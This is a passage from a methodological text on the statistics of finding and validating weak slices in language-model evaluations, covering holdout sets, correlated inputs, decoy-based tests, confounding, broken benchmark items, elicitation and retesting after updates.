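A holdout set limits the bias that comes from searching many slices for a high error rate. Suppose a search over 40 slices returns one with a 40% error rate, but its true error rate is 20%. A fresh sample from that slice will show about 20% on average. The evaluator has to correct for multiple comparisons only across the slices tested on the holdout set, however many the search covered. *SubROC* splits the data into two parts, searches one for subgroups and runs permutation-style tests on the other.

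An error gap measured on a holdout set still needs a statistical test. Suppose the overall error rate is 20% and the evaluator accepts any slice whose error rate on the holdout set is at least 10 points higher. A slice of 25 inputs whose true error rate is also 20% would be accepted about 11% of the time.

The holdout set also loses its value if the evaluator uses it repeatedly. If they check a slice, reword its criterion and check again on the same inputs, the holdout set becomes part of the search.

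An evaluator who can generate new inputs doesn't need a holdout set in advance. Madras and colleagues used half of their queries to propose patterns and the other half to test them. They measured the evidence with *e-values*. An e-value is like the payout from a $1 bet that a pattern exists, at odds that make the expected payout at most $1 if it doesn't. The evaluator can multiply e-values from successive batches of queries and stop at any time, whereas stopping as soon as an ordinary p-value looks significant produces extra false reports.

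A version of Benjamini–Hochberg for e-values brought the false discovery rate close to the 10% target, but it made an average of 36% fewer true discoveries for the same number of queries. The paper's own method, DISCO, recovers some of this loss by basing the correction on the number of patterns it actually tests instead of a maximum fixed beforehand. The drawback is that DISCO restricts what the searching model can learn from earlier results when choosing which pattern to test next.

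### Near-duplicate inputs

All the calculations so far assume that each input provides separate evidence. If ten questions are the same problem with different names and numbers, a model that can't solve one will probably fail the others too.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how reusing templates affects the variation in scores on GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that generates many variants of grade-school mathematics problems from templates. Across samples of 100 problems, a small model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template and 9.2 points when the problems came from 10 templates. With 10 templates, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only about half the time.

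For groups of *m* related inputs, the usual adjustment multiplies the standard error by:

**Inflation factor = √(1 + (m − 1)ρ)**

Here *ρ* is the *intraclass correlation*, which is 0 if results within a group are no more alike than results from different groups, and 1 if inputs in the same group always have the same result. Qiu estimated it at 0.74 for GSM-Symbolic templates. With ten variants of each template, the factor is 2.8, so 100 problems provide about as much information as 13 unrelated ones. If the inputs in the first example came in groups of five such variants, the margin of error would rise from 14 points to about 27, and the 20-point gap could easily be chance.

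Inputs from the same source are not always so similar. In SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, the correlation between tasks from the same code repository was only about 0.04. Miller found that accounting for related questions tripled the standard error on one reading-comprehension benchmark but raised it by only 10% on another.

Slicing can make duplication worse because a slice collects similar inputs. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, counted its 200 queries about harmful topics as 162 because some overlapped. Treating all 200 as independent would make its intervals too narrow by a factor of only 1.11. But all the redundant queries came from one source, whose 66 queries formed 28 groups. The same calculation for a slice containing only that source gives a factor of about 1.5.

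Repeating a test adds results but no new questions. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) notes that one well-known index runs a 30-question mathematics test ten times. If an analysis treats the 300 results as independent, adding runs can make the p-value arbitrarily small. Averaging the results for each question first, then comparing those averages, avoids this problem.

Evaluators should keep related inputs together when they shuffle results or set aside a holdout set. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) put all responses to a prompt on the same side of the split. Related inputs can be easy to miss. Qiu first split the GSM-Symbolic templates separately at each difficulty level, then found that 28 to 37 of the original questions behind the templates were on both sides.

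If a slice has very few sources, you can't estimate how much the sources differ from the slice's data alone. With ten templates, resampling whole templates gave intervals that contained the true score 85% of the time. The equivalent method failed every time when all 40 SWE-bench tasks came from one repository. Intervals were much better when they used an intraclass correlation estimated from other questions or earlier results. These contained a model's true average accuracy 93% to 98% of the time.

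### JANUS: comparing slices with shuffled decoys

Repantis and colleagues combined a correction for searching with a holdout check in a procedure called JANUS. It works as follows:

1. The evaluator fixes a list of yes-or-no properties of the inputs, such as "needs three look-ups", before looking at the errors. If errors suggested a property, they must come from inputs outside the audit.
2. The evaluator divides the inputs into a discovery set and a holdout set, and calculates each property's error gap on the discovery set.
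3. JANUS creates *decoys* by shuffling the yes-or-no labels of randomly chosen properties. A decoy has the same number of "yes" inputs as the original property but no connection to the errors.
4. It finds the smallest gap at which the estimated share of false patterns is at most 10%, and keeps every property with a gap at least that large.
5. It confirms a property if the gap on the holdout set has the same direction and is at least 10 points, with enough inputs on both sides.

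JANUS ignores the direction of a gap in the fourth step, so it can also find slices on which the model does unusually well. The estimated *false discovery proportion* at a threshold *t* is:

**Estimated proportion = (L / K) × D(t) / max(1, R(t))**

*L* is the number of real properties and *K* the number of decoys, while *R(t)* and *D(t)* are how many of each have a gap of at least *t*. Suppose *L* = 10 and *K* = 200, and 6 properties and 8 decoys pass a threshold of 25 points. Since 4% of the decoys pass by chance, about 0.4 of the 10 properties should too. Dividing 0.4 by the 6 that passed gives the estimated share that passed by chance, 7%, which is low enough.

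In their controlled task, where Claude Haiku 4.5 had to find codes in linked tables, the list had five basic properties and five combinations. JANUS confirmed six:

| Property | Error rate inside | Error rate outside | Gap, discovery | Gap, holdout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long look-up chain | 65.0% | 7.5% | +67 | +48 |
| Long chain and indirect question | 72.5% | 24.2% | +55 | +42 |
| Long chain, indirect question and similar names | 70.0% | 31.4% | +44 | +34 |
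| Long chain and similar names | 62.5% | 27.5% | +27 | +42 |
| Long chain and flattened tables | 57.5% | 29.2% | +27 | +30 |
| Needed rows near the ends of tables | 22.5% | 50.0% | −25 | −30 |

The first five rows reflect one difficulty. Half of the long-chain questions used flattened tables, which put the data in running text. If the format made no difference, those questions would have had the same 65% error rate as all long-chain questions, and the combination's gap would have been 38 points. The actual gap over the whole audit was 28 points, so flattened tables may have made long chains slightly easier. An evaluator who read only the fifth row might conclude that they made long chains harder. A statistical test can confirm that a combination has a high error rate without showing that each part contributes to it.

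The sixth pattern is a slice with fewer errors, and Repantis and colleagues treat it as specific to this experiment. When they repeated the analysis with 200 different splits of the same results, JANUS confirmed the long chain all 200 times but the sixth pattern only 144 times.

JANUS also audited two public benchmarks. Claude correctly answered 84 of 150 questions from MuSiQue, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. It correctly answered 56 of 115 from LongBench v2, whose questions are about long documents. JANUS tested 7 properties on MuSiQue and 41 on LongBench v2, and none passed even the discovery stage.

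By contrast, SliceLine, the search tool described earlier, found a slice of LongBench v2 with a 93% error rate. A separate analysis of that benchmark shows how easily large gaps appear by chance. Of 34 properties, 20 had a gap of at least 10 points on the 57 discovery inputs. Only one of these properties had a larger gap than 95% of the decoys, and its average gap fell from 36 points on the discovery set to 5 on the holdout set.

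### Are the decoys worth using?

Ordinary permutation tests with Benjamini–Hochberg at a 10% false discovery rate selected the same six patterns in the controlled task and none on the benchmarks. The maximum-statistic test selected three, and Benjamini–Hochberg at 5% selected two. All the selected patterns passed the holdout check.

To measure false reports, Repantis and colleagues shuffled the errors in each audit 50,000 times, so that any pattern had to be false. They also simulated data with one real pattern to see how large its gap had to be for JANUS to confirm it about 80% of the time:

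| Audit | False report, JANUS | False report, Benjamini–Hochberg | True gap JANUS needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled task | 3.3% | 1.4% | 36–37 points |
| MuSiQue | 2.6% | 1.6% | 36–37 points |
| LongBench v2 | 8.5% | 1.4% | 46–47 points |

Both columns of false reports include the holdout check. JANUS did especially badly on LongBench v2 because it had only 100 decoys for 41 properties. If one decoy and one property pass a threshold, the estimated false discovery proportion is 41%. A property can therefore pass on its own only if its gap is larger than those of all 100 decoys. When there are no real patterns, the largest of the 141 gaps belongs to a property about 29% of the time (41/141). In the simulation, at least one property passed the discovery stage 23% of the time, perhaps lower because the properties overlap. Raising the number of decoys to 1,000 lowered the chance of a false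 report after the holdout check from 8.4% to 3.7%.

For a fixed list of properties, permutation tests with Benjamini–Hochberg seem a better choice than JANUS because they are standard and their result does not depend on how many decoys the evaluator generates. Repantis and colleagues do not claim that JANUS is better, and they note that it does not guarantee a false discovery rate of 10%. The holdout check complicates guarantees for both methods, because filtering a list can change its false discovery rate.

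### What a null result means

*Power* is the probability of detecting a gap that exists. JANUS confirmed a true 10-point gap only 3.7% of the time in the simulation based on the MuSiQue audit, and only 1.5% of the time for LongBench v2.

These audits therefore provide very little evidence about whether Claude has moderate weaknesses on the two benchmarks. On MuSiQue, JANUS would report nothing in about 97% of audits if there were no patterns, and in about 96% if there were one 10-point gap. An evaluator who put the chance of such a gap at 50% before the audit should still put it at about 50% after JANUS reports nothing.

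A confidence interval is more informative than "no confirmed patterns". If a property splits the 150 MuSiQue questions in half and the measured gap is zero, the 95% interval runs from about −16 to +16 points. A 30-point weakness is then implausible, but a 10-point one is still possible. If several properties are reported, the intervals should be wider to allow for the number of comparisons.

Low power also makes the measured gaps that reach significance larger, on average, than the true gap. Suppose the true error rates are 30% in a slice of 50 inputs and 20% in the other 950. The standard error is 6.6 points, so the measured gap must be at least 13 points to be significant. That happens only about a third of the time, and the measured gap is then always larger than the true gap of 10 points.

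### How many inputs a 10-point gap requires

The standard error also gives a rough sample size. For an 80% chance of detecting a gap at the 5% significance level, the slice needs about:

**n₁ = 7.85 × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀) × n₁/n₀ ] / gap²**

The number 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 sets the significance level and 0.84 the power. The gap is a fraction, so 10 points is 0.1. The ratio *n₁/n₀* depends on how common the slice is. With error rates of 30% inside the slice and 20% outside:

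| Situation | Inputs in the slice | Inputs in the whole test set |
|---|---|---|
| One slice, half of the test set | 290 | 580 |
| One slice, 5% of the test set | 170 | 3,400 |
| One of 40 slices with a Bonferroni correction, 5% of the test set | 360 | 7,200 |
| One slice, 5% of the test set, inputs in groups of five variants (ρ = 0.74) | 680 | 14,000 |

The number of inputs needed grows with the inverse square of the gap, so a 5-point gap needs roughly four times as many as a 10-point gap. Errors in labelling slice membership also raise the number, because they usually shrink the measured gap. If the evaluator uses a holdout set, that set must contain this many inputs by itself, and the search for slices needs separate inputs.

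If a reporting rule requires a minimum gap, testing more inputs may not make a smaller gap detectable. JANUS requires a gap of at least 10 points on the holdout set. A true gap of exactly 10 points will miss this threshold about half the time, even with a million inputs, and a smaller gap will almost always miss it in a large sample. The planning formula given by Repantis and colleagues implies that a true gap of 15 points has an 80% chance of passing the holdout check with about 280 holdout inputs, if half of them belong to the slice and the error rate outside it is 40%.

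Some benchmarks have thousands of items, but Bowyer and colleagues point out that newer, specialised ones often have only tens to hundreds per task. An evaluator who uses one of these and suspects a moderate weakness in a rare slice will have to collect or generate more inputs. Generating 300 that fit the slice's description and 300 that don't would be enough to detect a 10-point gap at these error rates, provided the new inputs are not variants of one another.

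## Confounded, mis-scored and overly narrow slices

A larger sample helps rule out chance, but it doesn't show why a model does badly on a slice. A performance gap can appear in every new sample and still have nothing to do with the property the slice is named after.

### When another property explains the gap

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, of which 200 are legal. It gets 34% of the legal questions wrong and 16% of the others. The gap of 18 points is five times its standard error, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. However, many of the legal questions quote contracts or statutes, which makes them long:

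| | Legal questions | Errors | Error rate | Other questions | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 40 | 4 | 10% | 640 | 64 | 10% |
| Long | 160 | 64 | 40% | 160 | 64 | 40% |
| All | 200 | 68 | 34% | 800 | 128 | 16% |

Within each length band, the model does exactly as well on legal questions as on the rest. The whole gap arises because 80% of the legal questions are long, compared with 20% of the others. Length is a *confounder*, a property that tends to accompany the slicing criterion and itself affects the error rate. A holdout set from the same source would have the same mix of lengths, so it would show the same gap.

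A law firm that asks similar questions can expect about a third of the answers to be wrong, whatever the reason. But the gap could mislead a developer into buying legal training data, which would probably help little. Improving how the model handles long inputs would help more.

*Matching* removes the effect of length by pairing each legal question with a non-legal question of about the same length. In the example, the partners of the 200 legal questions would produce about 68 errors, the same number as the legal questions. However, some inputs may have no partner. If only legal questions run to 20 pages, the evaluator has to leave out the 20-page questions, and the result does not apply to them.

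*Regression* estimates the effects of several properties at once. For right and wrong answers, the usual choice is logistic regression:

**log(odds of an error) = β₀ + β₁ × legal + β₂ × long**

Here "legal" and "long" are 1 if the question has the property and 0 if not, and the odds are the chance of an error divided by the chance of a right answer. If the evaluator leaves out length, the odds of an error appear to be 2.7 times as high for legal questions as for others. With length included, legal questions have the same odds as others (β₁ = 0), and long questions have six times the odds of short ones. Regression can handle more confounders than matching can, but its result depends on the form of the equation. If length hurt the model only on legal questions, the equation would need another term for questions that are both legal and long.

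Both methods adjust only for properties the evaluator has recorded, and a coarse record leaves some confounding. If "long" covers everything from 1,000 to 20,000 words, the legal questions may still be the longest in that band.

Evaluators can also adjust for too much. Suppose legal questions lead the model to write rambling answers, and the rambling causes mistakes. Comparing only questions with equally long answers would then hide a real weakness on legal questions. Evaluators can avoid this by adjusting only for properties of the input.

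### Changing only the named property

A more direct test is a *minimal edit*, which changes one property of an input and keeps the rest the same. To test length, the evaluator could cut the 160 long legal questions down to the clauses needed to answer them, without changing the answers. To test the legal subject, they could turn a question about how many days' notice a tenant must give into one about how many days ahead a baker must order flour, keeping the dates and sentence structure. If the model does equally well on both versions, the legal subject is probably not causing the failures.

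An edit can easily change more than the evaluator intended. Cutting a contract to its relevant clauses shortens it but also removes distracting clauses. Replacing the distracting clauses with the same amount of obviously irrelevant text would help separate the effect of length from the effect of distraction.

A language model can also give different answers to the same question. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, and the evaluator edits only the 40 it got wrong. Even if the edits make no difference, the model will answer about 24 of those 40 correctly the second time. The evaluator should therefore ask the original questions again too, to see how many answers change without any edit.

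*TRUE* (Yang, 2026) automates this kind of intervention. A language model groups similar questions, compares the tested model's wrong answers with reference solutions, and proposes causes of failure. The system then adds a suspected cause to questions the tested model solved, and removes or simplifies it in questions the tested model failed. If an edit changes the right answer, the system recalculates it.

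Because causes can interact, Yang tests combinations of five suspected causes and divides the effect among them with *Shapley values*. A cause's Shapley value is the average change in accuracy from adding it, taken over every order in which the causes could be added. Suppose accuracy is 90% with neither of two causes, 60% with A, 80% with B, and 30% with both. Adding A lowers accuracy by 30 points if it comes first and by 50 if it comes second, so A accounts for the average, 40 points. B accounts for 20, the average of 10 and 30, and the two values add up to the full 60-point drop.

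The largest reported value was 0.37, for calculating areas in a group of basic mathematics questions. In a group of programs with loops and recursion, the largest was 0.27, for updating a variable when a condition should have prevented it.

These figures are less convincing as causal evidence than the method suggests. Removing the area calculation from a question about area makes it a different question, so the edit is hardly minimal. Yang also edits solved questions to make them fail and failed questions to make them succeed. If the model's answers vary between runs, some of these results would change without any edit, which would exaggerate the effect of both kinds of edit. Yang reports no control in which the model answered the unedited questions again.

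The ranking of causes by importance was also unstable. Yang repeated the analysis on random subsets of each group and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for no relationship. With 40 questions, tau was between 0.33 and 0.44 in all six groups. A tau of 0.33 means that two rankings agree on the order of two-thirds of the pairs, compared with half by chance. In every group, agreement was lower with 40 questions than with 20, though this may be noise because there were only three repetitions. The lists of causes were more consistent than their order.

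### Benchmarks that measure more than their name

Confounding can affect a whole benchmark. In BBQ, which tests whether models rely on social stereotypes, one question is about a grandfather and grandson trying to book an Uber. A model could fail it because of a stereotype about age or because it misidentified which person did what.

Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026), from a non-profit research institute, tries to separate such demands using *item response theory*. Psychologists developed this theory to work out from people's test answers how able each person is and how difficult each question is. BenchMIRT allows each question to draw on several abilities. A common form of the model, with two abilities, is:

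**P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − b))**

Here *θ₁* and *θ₂* are a model's strengths in the two abilities, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a₁* and *a₂* determine how much each ability matters for that question. Suppose *a₁* is 1.5, *a₂* is 0.1, and a model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. Raising its first ability by 1 would increase the chance to 82%, while raising its second by 1 instead would increase it only to 52%.

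Ai2 fitted BenchMIRT to the results of 100 models on more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, without indicating what each benchmark was supposed to measure. Two main abilities emerged, which Ai2 identified as general reasoning and safety. The table shows how strongly some benchmark scores correlated with each, ignoring the sign:

| Benchmark | Intended subject | Reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
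| MMLU-Pro | Difficult general questions | 0.97 | 0.21 |
| HarmBench | Harmful requests | 0.32 | 0.90 |
| XSTest | Refusing too much or too little | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| BBQ | Social bias | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| WMDP | Dangerous knowledge | 0.89 | 0.21 |

A low BBQ score may therefore reflect weak reasoning more than bias. Some benchmarks also contain groups of questions that measure different things. HarmBench's copyright questions, such as requests for song lyrics, had much less to do with safety than its other questions. In WildJailbreak, 250 of the 2,250 prompts are harmless and test for excessive refusal, and these were related more to reasoning.

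These are correlations across models, so they don't show why any one model failed. Developers who are good at improving reasoning may also take more care over bias, which would make BBQ scores correlate with reasoning ability even if the questions required very little reasoning. Ai2 notes that a different selection of benchmarks could produce different abilities, and that the models all date from March 2025 or earlier.

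In *Benchmark Profiling*, Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025) disabled the model parameters that mattered most for each of ten abilities and measured the effect on ten benchmarks. Most benchmarks drew on several abilities, and benchmarks with similar labels drew on different mixtures.

### Scores that reward the wrong answer

A slice can also look weak because the scoring penalises good answers. Zeng and colleagues found an example when they built a capability tree for Chatbot Arena (later LMArena). They ranked 64 models at every node by users' votes and looked for nodes where strong models ranked unexpectedly low.

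One such node had the description "Facilitating inclusive, ethical, and strategic communication and engagement across diverse and sensitive contexts". GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 ranked well below Zephyr-7B-β and Alpaca 13B on it, two much weaker models. Taken at face value, this ranking would mean that GPT-4 was bad at sensitive communication.

An automatic filter flagged 19.5% of the requests at this node as toxic, compared with 4.7% on the whole site. Zeng and colleagues then looked at votes between a toxic response and a non-toxic one, which was often a refusal:

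| | Whole site | This node |
|---|---|---|
| Voters preferred the toxic response | 50.9% | 86.8% |
| Voters preferred the toxic response or called a tie | 72.0% | 97.4% |

GPT-4 therefore lost votes for refusing requests that its developer wanted it to refuse.

The percentages for this node may come from as few as 38 votes, the smallest number that gives both 86.8% and 97.4%. About 80% of the node's requests weren't flagged as toxic, although the filter probably missed some toxic ones. Zeng and colleagues don't report GPT-4's rank at this node without the toxic requests, which would show how much of its low position those requests explain.

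### Broken test items

When reference answers or automatic tests are wrong, a slice may consist largely of broken items. Suppose 50 programming tasks in a benchmark ask for a new class, and for 15 of them the hidden tests accept only a class name that the instructions never mention. A model that solves 90% of sound tasks will fail about 18 or 19 of these 50, an error rate of 37%. If the tasks outside the slice are all sound, the error rate there is 10%, so the gap is 27 points. This gap will reappear on a holdout set, and probably with other models, because the faulty tests stay the same.

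Audits in 2026 found that such faults were common in two prominent benchmarks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* examined the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro, in which models have to add features to existing software. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated these in detail, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 broken. A separate review, in which five software engineers looked at each flagged task, identified 249 as broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the 731 tasks were broken.

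Some tests required details that the instructions didn't specify, and some instructions left out requirements or pointed towards the wrong behaviour. These faults make good solutions fail. Other tests checked so little that incomplete solutions could pass, which makes a model look better than it is. The engineers found this last fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents found it in 4.1%.

The best model in OpenAI's account passed 80.3% of the tasks and failed 144. If about 219 tasks are broken, all of its failures could in principle be on broken tasks, and it must have passed at least 75 broken ones. Slices found by analyzing its failures might therefore reflect flaws in the tests more than weaknesses in the model.

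OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro only months after making it. Its estimate may not be impartial, because the benchmark ranks OpenAI's own models, but others have found similar problems. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a separate audit of the whole benchmark that judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable.

The history of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, shows how far an error rate can exceed early estimates. Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs it, at first reported that second reviews of a random sample had found errors in about one problem in 20. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* put the share at 42%:

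| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Share with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% |
| Tier 4 (hardest) | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% |

These errors affect conclusions about what models can't do. Before the audit, Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* set aside 10% of the problems as possibly faulty and concluded that another 20% were probably beyond the models of the time. Since 42% of the problems had errors, many of the supposedly unreachable ones may have had wrong answers. We can't tell how many from the published counts, which don't separate out the faulty problems that models had failed to solve. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a summary on an agency's blog, reports that scores rose on the corrected version while the ranking of models stayed broadly the same. Wrong answers that affect all models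 alike may barely change the ranking but still make models look weak on a slice where they aren't.

An evaluator can guard against this by having someone check the items in a weak slice before drawing conclusions from it. The reviewer should also check items that the model got right, and a sample from outside the slice. Removing broken items only from the failures would make the model look better than it is, because the items it passed undeservedly would remain. OpenAI had its engineers form their own opinion from the instructions, tests and reference solution before they saw any analysis of the models' attempts, which makes them less likely to excuse a model's mistakes.

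### How narrow a slice should be

Even with sound items, an evaluator can describe a weakness too narrowly or too broadly. Suppose a model gets 200 of 2,000 questions wrong, and an evaluator tries a series of increasingly specific criteria:

| Criterion | Inputs | Errors | Error rate | Error gap | Excess errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Involves a date | 400 | 40 | 10% | 0 points | 0 |
| Requires counting days across the end of February | 40 | 24 | 60% | 51 points | 20 |
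| The same, in a leap year | 20 | 18 | 90% | 81 points | 16 |
| The same, in a leap year, for a car rental | 4 | 4 | 100% | 90 points | 4 |

The first criterion hides the weakness completely, just as the broad description of the exchange-rate questions did. The last criterion has the largest error gap but covers only four failures. Nothing suggests that car rentals matter. An evaluator who adds enough conditions can reach a 100% error rate for almost any group of failures.

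Excess errors help reveal an overly narrow description because they fall when an added condition excludes failures, but they shouldn't be the only test. The leap-year condition lowers them from 20 to 16, yet it is informative because the model fails on 90% of leap-year questions and only 30% of other February questions. A good check on any added condition is to compare the model's failure rates on new inputs that meet it and new inputs that meet only the broader criterion.

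Real results show the same effect of breadth. On MATH, Llama 3.1 8B got 44% of the questions right in a slice that QualEval described as understanding and manipulating complex numbers, close to its overall accuracy of 49%. EvalTree reported a more specific weakness for the same model, polynomial equations and their complex roots, where it got only 17% right. That slice may be very small, because one right answer out of six would also give 17%.

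Excess errors also help in choosing between unrelated slices. A slice of 10 inputs with a 60-point gap has 6 excess errors, while a slice of 400 inputs with a 10-point gap has 40. If all mistakes are equally bad, the larger slice deserves attention first, despite its smaller gap.

Some mistakes are often worse than others. Suppose the 10 inputs ask for a child's dose of a medicine, and the 400 ask for a summary with a word limit. If an evaluator considers one wrong dose as harmful as 50 overlong summaries, the 6 excess errors count as 300, far more than the 40 in the larger slice. A small slice can also matter because its inputs are more common in use than in the test set, as dose requests might be if a hospital adopted the model.

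Ten inputs are weak evidence, so if the failures are severe, it makes sense to write or collect more questions of that kind, and perhaps to restrict the model's use in the meantime.

### Failures that depend on a number

Semantic slicing assumes that inputs with similar meanings are similarly difficult. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, found failures that violate this assumption. They took nine templates for school mathematics problems and generated about 100,000 versions of each by changing the names and numbers. They tested three small models, taking the most common answer from several attempts to filter out random errors.

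In some cases, most of the failures had a single value in common:

| Model | Value | Share of failures in that template | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 1 cup of water | 86% | Converts the cup into teaspoons for no reason |
| GPT-OSS 20B (low reasoning effort) | 2/7 of the balls are blue | 82% | Gives 2/7 of 84 as 12, not 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Area of 35 | 81% | Gets 35 × 43 wrong |

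All versions of a template have the same topic, require the same steps and share nearly all their words, so any method that groups by meaning or skill would put them in one slice. The models' error rates on a whole template were often well below 1%. If a model fails on 0.1% of all versions, and a value that appears in 5% of them accounts for 82% of the failures, the error rate is 1.6% with that value and 0.02% without it. A benchmark with one or two questions from the template would almost certainly miss the difference.

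To find such values with fewer questions, Kim and colleagues used the *cross-entropy method*, which first samples all values equally often, then repeatedly shifts toward the values that appear in failures. Like any search that seeks out errors, this would exaggerate the failure rate, but the evaluator knows exactly how much more often the search picks each version and can correct for it. If the search picks a version ten times as often as equal sampling would, each failure on it counts as a tenth of a failure. In the best case, this gave an equally precise estimate with 156 times fewer questions. For templates in which failures were spread more evenly, it barely reduced the number of questions.

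The concentration might be weaker in other settings, because the study covers only small models and one type of problem, and leaves out model-template combinations with too few failures to analyse. Taking the most common of several answers also makes the pattern sharper than it would be for single answers. Still, the result is a reason to keep searching for failures by surface features such as numbers, names and formats. A regular expression can select every question containing "2/7", which an embedding is unlikely to do reliably.

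### From a weak slice to a missing capability

A model may have a skill but fail to use it because of how the evaluator asks. People often misread the resulting high error rate on a slice as a sign that the model lacks the skill. *Elicitation* means getting a model to show what it can do, for example through better instructions, tools or more time to reason.

Yang's experiments happen to illustrate this. GPT-4o mini answered the same 200 questions from each benchmark under four ways of prompting, two of which appear below. *Chain of thought* has the model write out its reasoning, and *Self-Refine* has it criticise and revise its own answer:

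| Benchmark | Chain of thought | Self-Refine |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (combining facts from several sources) | 32.0% | 15.0% |
| BBH (varied reasoning puzzles) | 71.5% | 60.5% |
| MATH | 76.0% | 75.0% |

An evaluator who used only Self-Refine would measure less than half the accuracy on HotpotQA that the model reaches with chain of thought. Changing the prompt also affects some benchmarks more than others, so it can create or remove an error gap between kinds of question. In the same study, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored slightly higher than GPT-4o mini on the general knowledge test MMLU but 26 points lower on MATH. That could be a real weakness, or the scoring program could have failed to recognise the format of some answers.

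The resources available to a model also affect its score. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a LessWrong discussion of early 2025 models, points out that OpenAI's announcements reported two FrontierMath scores each for o3 and o3-mini, one of at most 10% and one of at least 25%. The higher scores may have come from more computation, tools or a vote among several answers. A limit on answer length can also look like a weakness in mathematics, as the truncated responses in Yang and Hou's work showed.

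To check whether a weak slice reflects a missing capability, an evaluator can try several prompts and formats, allow longer answers and provide any tools that users would have. The evaluator should make the same changes for the comparison group. Suppose better instructions lower the error rate from 50% to 22% on questions about tables, and from 20% to 15% on all other questions. The gap shrinks from 30 points to 7, so most of the original gap came from the instructions. If the evaluator tries many prompts and keeps the best, they should measure the final gap on a holdout set.

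Success on a range of new problems is usually stronger evidence about a model's abilities than failure, because a model that fails may do better with a prompt nobody has tried. This matters most for dangerous capabilities. WMDP, for example, counts both refusing to give hazardous information and not knowing it as the desired result. A model could therefore get a reassuring score either because it doesn't know the answer or because it knows the answer but withholds it, and in the second case it might reveal the answer under a different prompt.

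High scores can mislead when a model has seen the test during training. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives this as a reason for abandoning the benchmark. Such exposure can also produce a false weak slice. If a model has memorised solutions to a benchmark's older tasks, any kind of task that became common only recently will look difficult by comparison.

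### Retesting after a change

A weak slice is a finding about one version of a system under one set of conditions. A new model, a reworded prompt or a different tool can remove the weakness or create another, and the overall score may not reveal the change. Suppose an update raises accuracy on 1,000 inputs from 80% to 84%. Accuracy on a slice of 50 of those inputs could still have fallen from 90% to 70%, with 10 more errors in the slice offset by 50 more correct answers elsewhere.

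Muse and colleagues argue that slices are the right level for such checks. One new failure means little, because a language model can improve overall and still fail on a few inputs that it previously got right. They cite a recommendation that an update fail the check if performance on any slice drops below a threshold, such as the previous version's performance. The threshold needs some allowance for chance, since scores on small slices will often drop slightly by luck.

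Running every test after every change is expensive, particularly for agents that spend a long time on each task. CASPER, the tool by Muse and colleagues, therefore predicts which slices an update has harmed. It first forms slices from the old version's results and trains a model to predict failure from the agent's logs. After an update, it runs only a few representative tasks from each slice, uses the new logs to estimate how much the risk of failure has changed, and ranks the slices by that change. The developer then runs the full tests for the top-ranked slices.

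Muse and colleagues report that this finds harmed slices sooner than testing them in random order, on every dataset and budget they tried. Random order is an easy baseline to beat, and a simpler rule, such as ranking slices by how many of the representative tasks newly fail, would have been a harder comparison.

CASPER can also rank only the slices it formed from the old version. If an update causes failures on one or two tasks in each of many slices, for example whenever a file name contains a space, no single slice will get much worse. Finding that pattern requires searching the new version's errors.
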